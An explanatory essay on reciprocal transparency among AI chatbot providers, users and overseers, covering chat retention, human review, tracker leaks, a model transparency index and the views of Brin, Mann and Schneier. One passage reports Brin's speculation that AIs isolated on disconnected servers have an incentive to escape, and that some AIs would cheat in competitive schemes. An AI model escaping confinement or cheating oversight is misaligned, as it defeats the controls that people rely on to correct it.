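# Reciprocal transparency between AI providers, users and overseers

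## What AI providers, users and overseers can see of one another

Reciprocal transparency is an arrangement in which people who are being observed can also observe those who watch them. The idea predates modern AI, and its classic cases concern police and citizens, or states and their subjects. It now also applies to AI companies, which can read, store and analyse the questions, drafts and private troubles that hundreds of millions of people share with their chatbots. Outsiders see far less of how these companies train, test and run their models. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether to correct this imbalance and, if so, whether to show outsiders more of the companies, show the companies less of their users, or do both.

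A provider is a company that develops an AI model or runs the service through which people use it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude or Google with Gemini. A user is a person or organisation that uses an AI service without controlling the model. An overseer is an outside body that checks providers: a regulator, a court, a government testing institute, an auditor or an independent researcher. The roles can overlap. A researcher who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account and publishes the results is both a user and an overseer. Each party can watch the other two, so information can flow in six directions.

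| Observer | Observed | What the observer can see in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | User | Prompts, uploaded files, device and location data, habits of use |
| User | Provider | Settings, a copy of the user's own data, published reports on models and rules for their behaviour |
| Overseer | Provider | Model outputs, published documents and traffic on the tester's own devices; more only where the provider agrees or the law compels it |
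| Provider | Overseer | Legal demands, questions, published findings, activity on testers' accounts |
| Overseer | User | Complaints, chats that users hand over, chats that a court or authority obtains from the provider |
| User | Overseer | Published audits, rulings and research |

The top row carries by far the most information. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, calls the chatbot companies' records a "one-way window into our most private thoughts and behaviors". Cotton explains users' candour by citing an old finding in psychology that people admit more to a computer than to another person because they expect less judgement from it. How much of such an admission a company keeps, and who reads it, depends on the company's terms, which vary by provider.

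### One conversation inside the provider

Suppose a woman in Ohio uses a consumer ChatGPT account to ask whether she should see a doctor about a lump in her neck. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, the company collects her question and any photograph she adds, along with her IP address, the time, her browser and device, her approximate location and the features she uses. On the Free and Go plans, which show ads, it also logs the ones she looks at, and advertisers may tell it what she has bought from them.

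Google collects much the same data from Gemini users under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). On phones, system permissions can also give it access to call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes.

OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. It erases Temporary Chats, meant for conversations the user does not want to keep, within the same period. Anthropic also removes deleted Claude chats from its storage within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. However, Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for new or resumed conversations with users who let it train models on their chats. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit.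 Switching off a setting called Keep Activity cuts the period for future chats to 72 hours. Terms.Law, which summarises such terms, lists the same default periods.

Users cannot always delete their chats from a provider's systems. OpenAI may keep content that led to a ban or that a subpoena covers, and its promise to delete chats within 30 days does not apply to chats it has already separated from the user's account and identity for training. If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. It detaches the copy from the user's account, so the user can no longer delete it.

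Software may examine a message even if no employee does. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. It also estimates users' ages, and if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, it can alert the parent when it detects a serious safety concern. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that score a message for signs of a rule violation. An earlier Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, allowed the company to keep flagged prompts for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. These limits may have changed, since the same statement sets ten years for conversations that users submit as feedback, while a later Anthropic help page sets five.

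Some customers' data is now kept longer when they use stronger models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) has required all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, and from later models of similar capability, to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The company says the storage is for safety work. The rule affects only customers without consumer accounts, since Anthropic already retained consumer chats.

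Google describes in some detail how people review Gemini chats. Trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Turning off Keep Activity ends this kind of review for future chats unless the user sends feedback, but people may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public. The monitoring clause in OpenAI's policy does not specify who reads a chat or what prompts the review, and refers users to a separate page. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports an audit in which only 6 of 30 AI products let users block human review.

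The woman's question may also be used to train a later model. OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Google trains on them while the Keep Activity setting is on, but by default it excludes audio, video and screen-sharing from Gemini's live mode. In 2025, Anthropic asked all its existing consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and they had to answer to keep using Claude after 8 October.

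According to ConductAtlas, a service that records companies' terms, Anthropic's privacy policy of 12 January 2026 allows training on chats that users send as feedback or that the company flags for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Users may share more than they expect when they send feedback. Clicking Claude's thumbs-down button stores the entire conversation, and Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats as context when a user with Keep Activity off submits a comment. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, said that outsiders do not really know what data the companies remove before training or how they try to clean it.

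Courts and police get access to chats through the provider. OpenAI may disclose a user's data to government authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties where the law requires it. It may also do so if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms or the law, or to protect the safety of users, employees or the public. This wording allows OpenAI to refer a user to the police without a court order. Google commits to complying with legal process and enforceable government requests.

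Civil litigation can also force a provider to keep chats that a user has deleted. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. The users who wrote them were not parties to the case. OpenAI published answers to users' questions about the order and promised to report any changes to it.

### What leaves the conversation

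*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examines who besides the provider receives data when people use chatbots. The team, based mostly at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, studied nine services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. They looked for trackers, which are pieces of code from advertising or analytics companies that report what a visitor does on a site or in an app. The manuscript dates from September 2026, and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium has accepted it, according to Zahn in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*.

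*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests that researchers ran in Spain in May 2026. They inspected website sessions with Chrome's developer tools. For the eight services with Android apps, they used a specially equipped Pixel phone and also analysed the apps' code. They entered health questions a patient might ask, and varied whether they ignored, rejected or accepted cookies, whether they used a guest, free or paid account, and whether they shared the conversation. Pilot runs gave the same result each time, so they analysed each combination once.

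The researchers found 124 outside domains belonging to 44 organisations, and every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The last finding is weaker for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, because they counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's tracking services as third parties even in those companies' own chatbots.

Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on material from the conversations themselves, which is more serious than contacting a tracker, since that need not reveal what anyone typed. Five websites sent out the conversation's web address. Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent its title, which may name a diagnosis because the AI writes it by summarising the user's question. When a user shared a Grok chat, Grok's page also sent a screenshot and the latest prompt. Perplexity's Android app sent users' typed text to a testing service called Wingify.

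A chat's web address can reveal as much as its text. Narseo Vallina Rodríguez, one of the researchers, explains in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* that anyone who has the link can open the chat where access controls are weak or absent. Grok's links were public by default. In many cases the material was also sent with an identifier for the person, such as an advertising cookie or a hashed email address. Hashing turns an address into a fixed string of characters, and the same address always produces the same string. An advertising company that already knows the address can compute the string, find the match and add the chat to an existing profile. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) makes this point against the idea that hashes are anonymous.

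None of this proves that the recipients read anyone's chats. LeakyLM, the team's earlier report on four of the services, from May 2026, presented evidence that recipients could read chats but none that they had. For the larger study, the researchers planted test links in Grok conversations, and requests for those links came from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. The count does not show whose software or staff opened them.

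Refusing cookies helped more on some chatbots than on others. Across the study, 80.8% of the third-party services remained active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies, though some of these services may receive nothing sensitive. Trackers kept collecting data after a refusal on four of the nine chatbots. On Claude, refusal stopped Meta's tracker and the forwarding of data to eleven advertising and marketing platforms. But according to the LeakyLM report, at least in May, a customer-support service called Intercom still received, about every two minutes, the address of the page a signed-in Claude user was viewing, whatever the user's cookie choice. The study found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. It left out business subscriptions, so the results do not carry over to them.

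Ad blockers offer only partial protection because they can't detect server-side tracking, which also limits what outside researchers can learn. An ordinary tracker works in the browser, which contacts the advertising company directly, so a blocker or a researcher can see the request. In server-side tracking, the browser contacts only the chatbot company, whose own computers then pass the data on. The researchers inferred that data was forwarded from Claude to eleven platforms because the site loaded a configuration file into the browser. They would have had much less evidence if the company had kept that file on its servers. "Most users have no way of knowing this is happening," Aniketh Girish, another of the researchers, told Zahn's publication.

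*Tracking Conversations* (2026) also found that 15 of the 20 chatbots it tested shared conversation addresses or chat identifiers with outside companies. Three sent the text of prompts and replies to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors did on the page. These details go out of date quickly. In May the IMDEA team saw ChatGPT send chat titles from free accounts to Google Analytics, but Zahn does not list ChatGPT among the services with the same leak in the later study.

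Perplexity stopped sending data to Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, three days after a class action over the practice was filed in the United States. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of chatbot tracking, notes a similar complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, and the researchers leave open whether their work influenced the change. xAI, which makes Grok, had not replied to the researchers by September, five months after they sent it their findings. They also informed data protection authorities in the EU and Britain. Spain's authority cited the work in May and asked for a discussion at the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators meet. In late September, del Castillo (2026) reported in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that European authorities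 were examining the findings.

### What comes back to the user

A user's view of the provider begins with the settings page, where she can delete a chat, stop her chats from being used for training, open a temporary conversation or, on Gemini, change the auto-delete timer. These controls affect what the provider does with her data from then on, but she learns little from them about what it has already done.

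A user can also ask for a copy of her data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 1,633,986 such requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company refused 534, with an average response time under 72 hours. The company also received 751,976 deletion requests and carried out 739,248 of them in whole or in part. A large provider can therefore handle access requests on this scale. But the copy mostly gives the user back her own prompts, the replies and her account details. OpenAI's list of users' rights covers access, correction, deletion, restriction, transfer, withdrawal of consent, complaint and information about how the company processes the data. It doesn't include a right to see an access log, which would show who opened a chat and when.

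Users learn about the models themselves from what providers choose or are obliged to publish. For major releases, this usually includes a system card describing the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Some providers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Users can use these rules to tell whether a strange answer breaks the company's policy, but they can't check how the company trained the model to follow the rules.

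The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much providers publish overall. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products.) Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers a specific piece of information, such as the five main sources of a given kind of training data or the energy that training consumed. The researchers collected what the companies had published or submitted, scored it and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

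The mean score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have no incentive to seek a high one. The three leaders, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. One possible explanation for their high scores is that corporate buyers, unlike people with free accounts, can ask questions before signing a contract.

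Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the models' economic effects. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies that let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, were not always open about the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights and scored 32 and 26. Most companies published test results for their flagship models, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score on a public test may partly reflect a model having been trained on the answers.

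The fall in the mean score from 58 to 40 is less reliable than the finding that scores are low. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it made several of them stricter, so a company could publish exactly what it had published a year earlier and lose points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the index for the first time, all with low scores. Without them the 2025 mean is about 49, so they would account for roughly half of the apparent drop.

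The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The 2024 reports had disclosed much information that was not previously public. In 2025, the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared reports the year before. A lower score can therefore result from a company declining to submit a report as well as from a decision to withhold specific information, and the public cannot easily tell which.

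Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its 2025 score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points under the same new indicators. Stricter marking alone would not easily explain that difference.

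Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect the labour market, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report AI-generated or uploaded images of child sexual abuse, for example, while the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

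This is compatible with the index, in which usage data was among the most opaque topics, because the two exercises measure different things. Wan and colleagues scored companies against a fixed standard and averaged the results, while Partnership on AI rated the leading organisations separately from the rest of the field and found "significant" progress on usage data only among the leaders. Both findings can arise when a few companies study their own traffic and publish the results, which they can do without exposing individual users.

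We would also expect this pattern if companies choose what to publish. Figures on popular uses advertise the product, while a count of serious incidents can bring lawsuits and regulation. Partnership on AI adds that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. An overseer may then learn of an incident that affected users never hear about.

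## The case for openness in both directions

One response to one-way observation is to let the observers keep watching and give everyone else the same view. David Brin, an American science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, argued for this in *The Transparent Society* (1998), when people worried about street cameras and credit records. Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who builds wearable computers, independently developed a related idea, partly by taking cameras into shops that did not want them. Both have since written about AI.

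In the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two cities where cameras on every lamp post have nearly ended street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, but homes stay private. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter there is careful to respect the suspect's rights because she knows strangers are watching. Brin admits he would find it hard to get used to either city, but he thinks they are the only two options.

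### Why Brin distrusts privacy rules

Brin's argument starts with cameras, which he expected to keep getting smaller, cheaper and more mobile until no law could keep them out. The price of a disguised video camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. He also expected people to welcome cameras. The English town of King's Lynn installed sixty, and by his account crime in and near the areas they covered fell to a seventieth of its former level. He offers no comparison with similar towns, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused. But his claim that people would welcome cameras depends only on police and voters being impressed, and Britain soon had over 300,000. He is less sure that the public will be able to watch the people behind the cameras, and writes that "the jury is still out" on whether transparency is inevitable.

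Brin thinks privacy laws mostly restrain people who lack the means to evade them. He likes the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that such laws only make the bugs smaller. In *Akademos*, an essay that summarises the book, Brin gives the example of credit companies that are not allowed to hold bankruptcy records for more than seven years, so they ship them to offshore "data havens". If he is right, a well-connected lender can still get the record, while the customer believes it is gone.

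Perhaps his best point in the same essay is that people can check that they know something far more easily than they can check that somebody else doesn't. A citizen with a right to read her police file can tell whether she is reading it. If the law instead orders the police to destroy the file, she has to take their word that they did.

Brin regards criticism as the only known remedy for error, but observes that people in power hate it and will avoid it unless others can see enough to criticise them anyway. He argues that science, courts, elections and markets all depend on this scrutiny and fail when secrecy obstructs them. He therefore ranks accountability above privacy. He thinks a free people can demand some privacy, but doubts that people who cannot hold their rulers to account will stay free for long.

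Brin also claims that no society has ever thrived by relying on secrecy to protect its citizens. The secret ballot is an awkward case for this claim, because it protects voters from employers and landlords by keeping anyone from learning how they voted, and it protects the weak at least as much as the strong. Brin allows exceptions. He would hide the location of shelters for battered women and fiercely guard psychiatric records. He proposes a test of plausible harm, under which the case for secrecy is stronger the more damage a piece of information could do if someone released it unfairly. Part of *The Transparent Society* discusses conditions under which openness fails to produce accountability and secrecy may be the only hope for "the little guy".

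### The restaurant

Diners in a crowded restaurant could easily stare at one another, but they mostly don't. Brin explains that a man who stares is in plain view of the woman he is watching and of everyone else in the room. If she catches him, he is more embarrassed than she is, even if she has food in her teeth. He expects this, so he looks away, and the diners enjoy a fair amount of privacy without masks, blindfolds or inspectors.

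Now suppose that regulators make the restaurant put paper screens between the tables. The diners feel more private, but a voyeur can poke a hole in the paper and watch for as long as he likes. The screen also hides him from his target, so the risk of being seen no longer restrains him.

The argument holds only if people can see who is watching them and onlookers take their side. Brin makes the second condition explicit in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, his 2008 reply to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had objected that openness favours those who already hold power. Brin writes that our culture treats snooping as a worse sin than anything the snoop may overhear.

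Visibility doesn't create that attitude by itself. People in small villages see a great deal of one another and still gossip. Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance* summarises a talk in which Brin warned that citizens who had stripped their elites of secrecy might still oppress each other, with 51% openly voting to suppress the other 49%. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than nonconformity, but he doesn't say how a society without such a culture would acquire it.

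### Watching from below

Mann cares more about who may use cameras than about whether they will spread. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) use "surveillance" for organisations observing people and "sousveillance", from the French words for "below" and "to watch", for people observing those in authority. They call it "coveillance" when equals observe each other, as when one passer-by films another.

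In later work with Mir Adnan Ali, Mann defined the first two terms by authority. Watching is surveillance if the watcher has authority over the person watched, and sousveillance if not. In their definition, someone has authority only if he can impose his will on another person and does so legitimately. John Danaher, a legal philosopher writing for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, objects that this leaves out many of the worst cases of surveillance, in which the watcher has power but no right to it, and he would drop legitimacy from the definition.

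*Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, a 2016 paper by Mann, classifies societies by how far they permit or prohibit surveillance relative to sousveillance. Mann calls a society that balances the two an "equiveillance society". The balance is between what each side is permitted to do, so a shopper need not own as many cameras as the shop, but a shop that films its customers and forbids them to film back is out of balance.

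Ali and Mann also give an economic reason for openness in both directions. If both parties to a deal record it, each can later prove what the other promised, which makes the deal less risky for both. Danaher replies that some people will take the recording as a sign of distrust and walk away. He adds that an authority can impose surveillance without asking anyone, whereas a person who wants to record an exchange needs the other party to stay in it.

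### Cameras in the shops

In 2001 Mann and his students tested sousveillance in five performances in the shopping district of a large English-speaking Canadian city. They followed the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied unspoken rules by breaking them. In the first, a performer walked through busy evening streets with a projector that threw live video of passers-by onto the pavement. The picture carried a ".com" address, so people took it for advertising and asked what he was selling. They rarely objected to appearing in it. In the second, the performer hid the camera, and people hunted for it, sometimes with amusement. The equipment seemed less playful in shopping malls, where a confrontation with guards was more likely.

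For the third performance, the wearer added an ordinary head-mounted camera that clicked and flashed every 19 seconds. Shop staff and guards often objected, and how strongly depended on the wearer's excuse. The confrontation escalated when wearers refused to stop, but stayed neutral when they said that a contract obliged them to take pictures. Staff usually accepted the camera when wearers could not stop because the device had jammed or was screwed to their heads. Mann and colleagues call this the "will not/may not/cannot" hierarchy. In one version, the wearer told an imaginary boss over a headset that people seemed to mind having their pictures taken, and the hostility disappeared.

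The team had earlier used hidden cameras to record shop staff answering questions about the dark domes on their ceilings. Staff in one shop called them temperature sensors, and the owner of a record shop said they were light fixtures. In the fourth performance, the performers returned wearing screens and played the recordings to the staff. In the fifth, they wore domes of their own, which might or might not have contained cameras, and carried a glossy brochure that presented the domes as a fashion product. On one occasion, a series of people entered a shop in larger and larger domes until somebody complained.

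Nobody would take responsibility for the shops' own cameras. Some managers posed as sales clerks and told the performers to get the manager's permission. Managers said head office had ordered the cameras, and head offices said insurers required them. Objections to the performers' cameras were strongest in places with the most cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellers.

Mann and colleagues had expected staff to object more to the challenge to their authority than to the pictures. The reactions support this, since they varied with the wearer's excuse even though the camera took the same pictures. But the paper doesn't count how many staff objected or gave way, and the team both staged the encounters and judged the reactions. The results are also less encouraging for individuals than the paper's frequent use of the word "empowerment" suggests. Guards gave way when an employer or a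 faulty machine seemed responsible for the filming, but resisted when the wearer simply chose to film.

### General openness or a right to record

Brin has adopted Mann's word "sousveillance", and calls it "the wellspring of freedom" on *David Brin's transparency page*. But Brin wants everyone to be able to see, which includes the government seeing citizens and neighbours seeing each other, while Mann wants people under observation to be free to record their observers. Brin's second city works only if the police open their cameras to the public. Mann's shopper doesn't need that access because she brings her own camera.

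Brin rejects transparency that applies only to the powerful because someone would have to decide who counts as a dangerous elite, and he expects elites to control that decision and exploit every exception. Mann and colleagues worry more about everybody watching everybody, which they write may only serve "the existing dominant power structure" by making data collection normal. They also have little faith in privacy regulation, because it leaves outside bodies in control of the information and gives the individual little say.

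### What they have written about AI

Most of Brin's proposals on AI concern machines watching other machines. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, rejects three futures that he thinks the industry takes for granted: AIs as corporate slaves, as ever-expanding blobs, or as one merged system. He wants AIs to have separate identities so that they can be rivals. AIs that expose a rival's faults would earn memory, processing power or access to real-world resources. Those that grow and behave well could reproduce by dividing into smaller AIs, which would keep the competition fair. He agrees that the competition needs rules and referees, and he expects some AIs to cheat. Brin (2026) compares the arrangement to the way lawyers, businesses and scientists already check one another.

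Brin's doubts about prohibition extend to AI. In an excerpt from his latest book, published in Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he predicts that a forced pause on AI research would drive talent into secret laboratories. Scientists did pause some genetic engineering in 1975, but he thinks that worked because the participants were few, known and transparent. In his May 2026 updates to *AIlien Minds*, he argues that isolating AIs on disconnected servers gives them an incentive to escape, and that those that succeed will be the ancestors of later AIs.

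Brin does want one legal mandate. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he calls for a unique digital licence for every AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf). This fits his general view, since it would make agents more visible, but it would be hard to apply. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. That is a problem for Brin's rewards and penalties, which need a lasting individual to receive them.

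Mann argues that sensing between people and machines has to work in both directions, because a person can't control a system without seeing how it responds. He counts it as surveillance when a learning algorithm senses people, though he thinks some surveillance is useful, like a sensor that turns on a light. He objects to devices that watch people and reveal very little about themselves. He once opened a motion sensor to see how it worked and found that someone had ground the numbers off all the chips. To show what happens when people can't see how a system responds, he built a light switch that has a delay of three to five seconds and doesn't respond to about one press in ten. People press it again and turn the light off before it has come on.

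Applying Brin's argument to AI companies takes some inference. It would let a provider go on collecting chats but would also let users learn who reads them, when the company reports someone to the police and which firms receive the data. The publisher's description of *The Transparent Society* comes close to this in suggesting that people should know who buys the data that credit bureaus sell. Brin probably wouldn't want everyone's chats made public, since a question about a lump in the neck can be nearly as private as the psychiatric records he would protect. Only the cameras in police headquarters, and not those on the lamp posts, would therefore carry over from his second city to chatbots.

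Mann's argument implies that users should have a right to save their sessions, log what their own devices send out and publish what they find. A provider whose terms forbade this would resemble the shop with the ceiling domes. In Mann's terms, the IMDEA researchers were practising sousveillance when they caught chatbot sites passing chat titles to advertising companies.

### The diner behind the screen

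The woman in Ohio who asks ChatGPT about her neck is like a diner in Brin's restaurant with the paper screens. She can't tell whether an employee, a contractor, a classifier or nobody is looking at her question. Other users can't tell either, so nobody can shame whoever looks. By Brin's reasoning, a privacy promise alone should give her little comfort.

The restaurant analogy is less useful as a guide to the remedy. A restaurant can expose a voyeur by taking down its screens, but a provider that opened its servers to everybody would expose its users too. A person can watch only so many tables, while software can scan every message and can't be embarrassed into stopping. The people who run the software might feel embarrassed, but users don't know who they are. The provider also has more power than a fellow diner, since it can close a user's account and she can do little in return except leave.

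Mann's camera doesn't help her much more, because it would show only a building from outside a data centre and racks of machines from inside. Recording her own browser's traffic, as the IMDEA team did, would not reveal server-side tracking.

The premise that nobody can stop surveillance is also weaker for AI chats than it was for cameras. Anyone can buy a hidden camera, but a few well-known companies hold most of the chats, which is closer to the conditions that Brin credits for the pause of 1975. A provider has to receive a question to answer it but doesn't have to keep it for long, as Google's 72-hour option shows. Legal pressure may also have led Perplexity to stop sending data to Meta's tracker, but such a lawsuit depends on someone first noticing where the data goes.

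An access log could replace the glance across the room, much as Norway lets taxpayers see who has looked up their tax records. But the provider would write the log, and a user couldn't tell from reading it whether the company had left entries out. Brin's point about verification therefore helps her only with the entries she can see. To trust that the log is complete, she would need a system that makes omissions detectable, or an overseer with access to the provider's own records.

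## The case for more openness from the more powerful side

Under Brin's scheme, a user would learn more about her provider but could do little with most of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this kind of objection in a Wired essay, *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), which Brin answered the same year. Schneier accepts that mutual disclosure can preserve the balance between two people who start out equal, but argues that it fails when one of them already has more power, because that person can do more with what they learn.

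Schneier's main example is a police officer who stops someone and asks for identification. The officer can use the name to search police databases, open a record on the person or add them to a secret terrorist watch list. The person can ask for the officer's ID in return but can't do anything comparable with it. He also mentions a doctor who tells a patient to undress, where it would make no sense for the patient to ask the doctor to undress first.

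Unequal power explains the officer example better than the doctor example. Knowing the officer's name is at least some use, but a patient normally benefits from being examined and would gain nothing from seeing the doctor undressed.

Schneier concludes that forced openness is generally good when imposed on government, because it narrows the gap in power between government and the public. Imposing it on ordinary people widens that gap, which he considers generally bad. He wants cameras on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and opposes mass surveillance without warrants. He cites Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years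 instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

The example of a police officer checking someone's identity is a weaker objection to Brin's full proposal than to a simple exchange of names. In a comment on the blog copy of Schneier's *Privacy and Power*, a reader called Karellen pointed out that Brin would also let people see the officer's database searches and challenge the record, and would abolish secret watch lists. Another reader answered that anyone who trusts the police to disclose all that might as well trust them to respect privacy. Full disclosure would make abuse easier to prove, but the two sides would still be unequal because the officer could still arrest people.

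### Power as an exponent

Schneier suggests thinking of a person's power as "the exponent in an equation" that determines the value of new information to them. He doesn't write out the equation, but a simple version raises the number of facts someone holds to the level of their power, which could be, for example, 1 for a user and 2 for a provider.

| Facts each side holds about the other | Value to the user | Value to the provider | Provider's lead |
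|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 380 |

If both sides start with two facts about each other and each discloses eight more, the provider's lead grows from 2 to 90. The user needs 100 facts about the provider to match the 10 it holds about her, and 400 if it holds 20. Disclosing less also helps her, because she needs only 25 facts if the provider holds 5.

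These numbers are invented to illustrate a metaphor. Power has no unit of measurement, and a fact about a lump in someone's neck is not interchangeable with a fact about a data centre. Brin (2013), in *deep insights on info age problems*, fairly complains that Schneier never backed the exponent with research. But the argument against equal disclosure needs only the weaker assumption that the stronger party gains more from each fact. If the provider simply gained twice as much per fact, equal disclosure would still widen its lead, though the user could catch up by learning twice as many facts as the provider.

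In his 2008 reply, Brin also replaced "information" with "secrets" in the metaphor. He argued that powerful people gain more from secrets too, so a secretive society suits them. That is a good reason to make a provider more transparent, but it gives users no reason to be more open themselves.

### Brin's replies and a company with millions of users

Brin and Schneier both want citizens to be able to record the police. They disagree about whether ordinary people can keep their own information private while demanding openness from the powerful.

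Brin replies that elites would define who counts as dangerous. That is a serious problem for a rule about "the powerful" in general, but an AI provider is easier to define because a law can refer to what the company does. Some cases are still hard. A police department that uses a chatbot is a user with more power than many providers, and a two-person start-up running a small model is a provider with very little power. Companies would also lobby over any size threshold. But a sensible threshold would cover a company with hundreds of millions of users, so Brin's reply is weakest when applied to the largest providers.

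Brin also asks for one case in history in which elites let themselves be blinded. The secret ballot again poses a problem for his argument. Helen Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, notes that the opposite rule applies to citizens' representatives, who must vote openly so that the public can hold them to account. This combination of secrecy for citizens and openness for their representatives is close to what Schneier wants.

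But a user can't check that a provider has deleted her question the way a voter can check that she is alone in the booth. Brin's doubt that the powerful will stay blind therefore applies more strongly to an AI company than to a polling station. His own remedy has a similar weakness. Commenting on Schneier's essay, Boing Boing (2008) objected that nobody can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything, and cited a secret online system that Britain had given its richest taxpayers. The same doubt applies to an access log that the provider writes itself.

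Brin's strongest reply is that citizens can pool their power through organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which use members' dues to hire good lawyers and technical experts. Brin also proposes stronger protection for whistle-blowers and "henchman's prizes" for insiders who reveal their bosses' schemes. In the invented example, an organisation with a power of 1.5 would need about 22 facts, instead of 100, to match a provider that holds 10.

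Pooling data has already helped people find out what an AI company stores about its users. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. The researchers examined 2,050 "memories", notes that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations. Only 4% were saved after an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their memories.

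The exact shares are uncertain. The team searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so it could miss requests phrased differently. It also used GPT-4o to label sensitive data, and those labels agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average. But one user checking her own account could not have found the pattern. Finding it still didn't give the group any control over OpenAI.

A very large number of users can make each one harder to recruit to a campaign, but it also makes an organisation easier to fund. McCluskey argues in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* that influence such as lobbying for sugar import quotas survives publicity because each person who loses from it loses too little to change their vote. Someone whose chat title reaches an advertiser may likewise lose too little to join a campaign. But an organisation needs support from only a tiny fraction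 of users. If one in 10,000 of 500 million users gave $20 a year, it would have $1 million a year, enough for a small team of engineers and lawyers.

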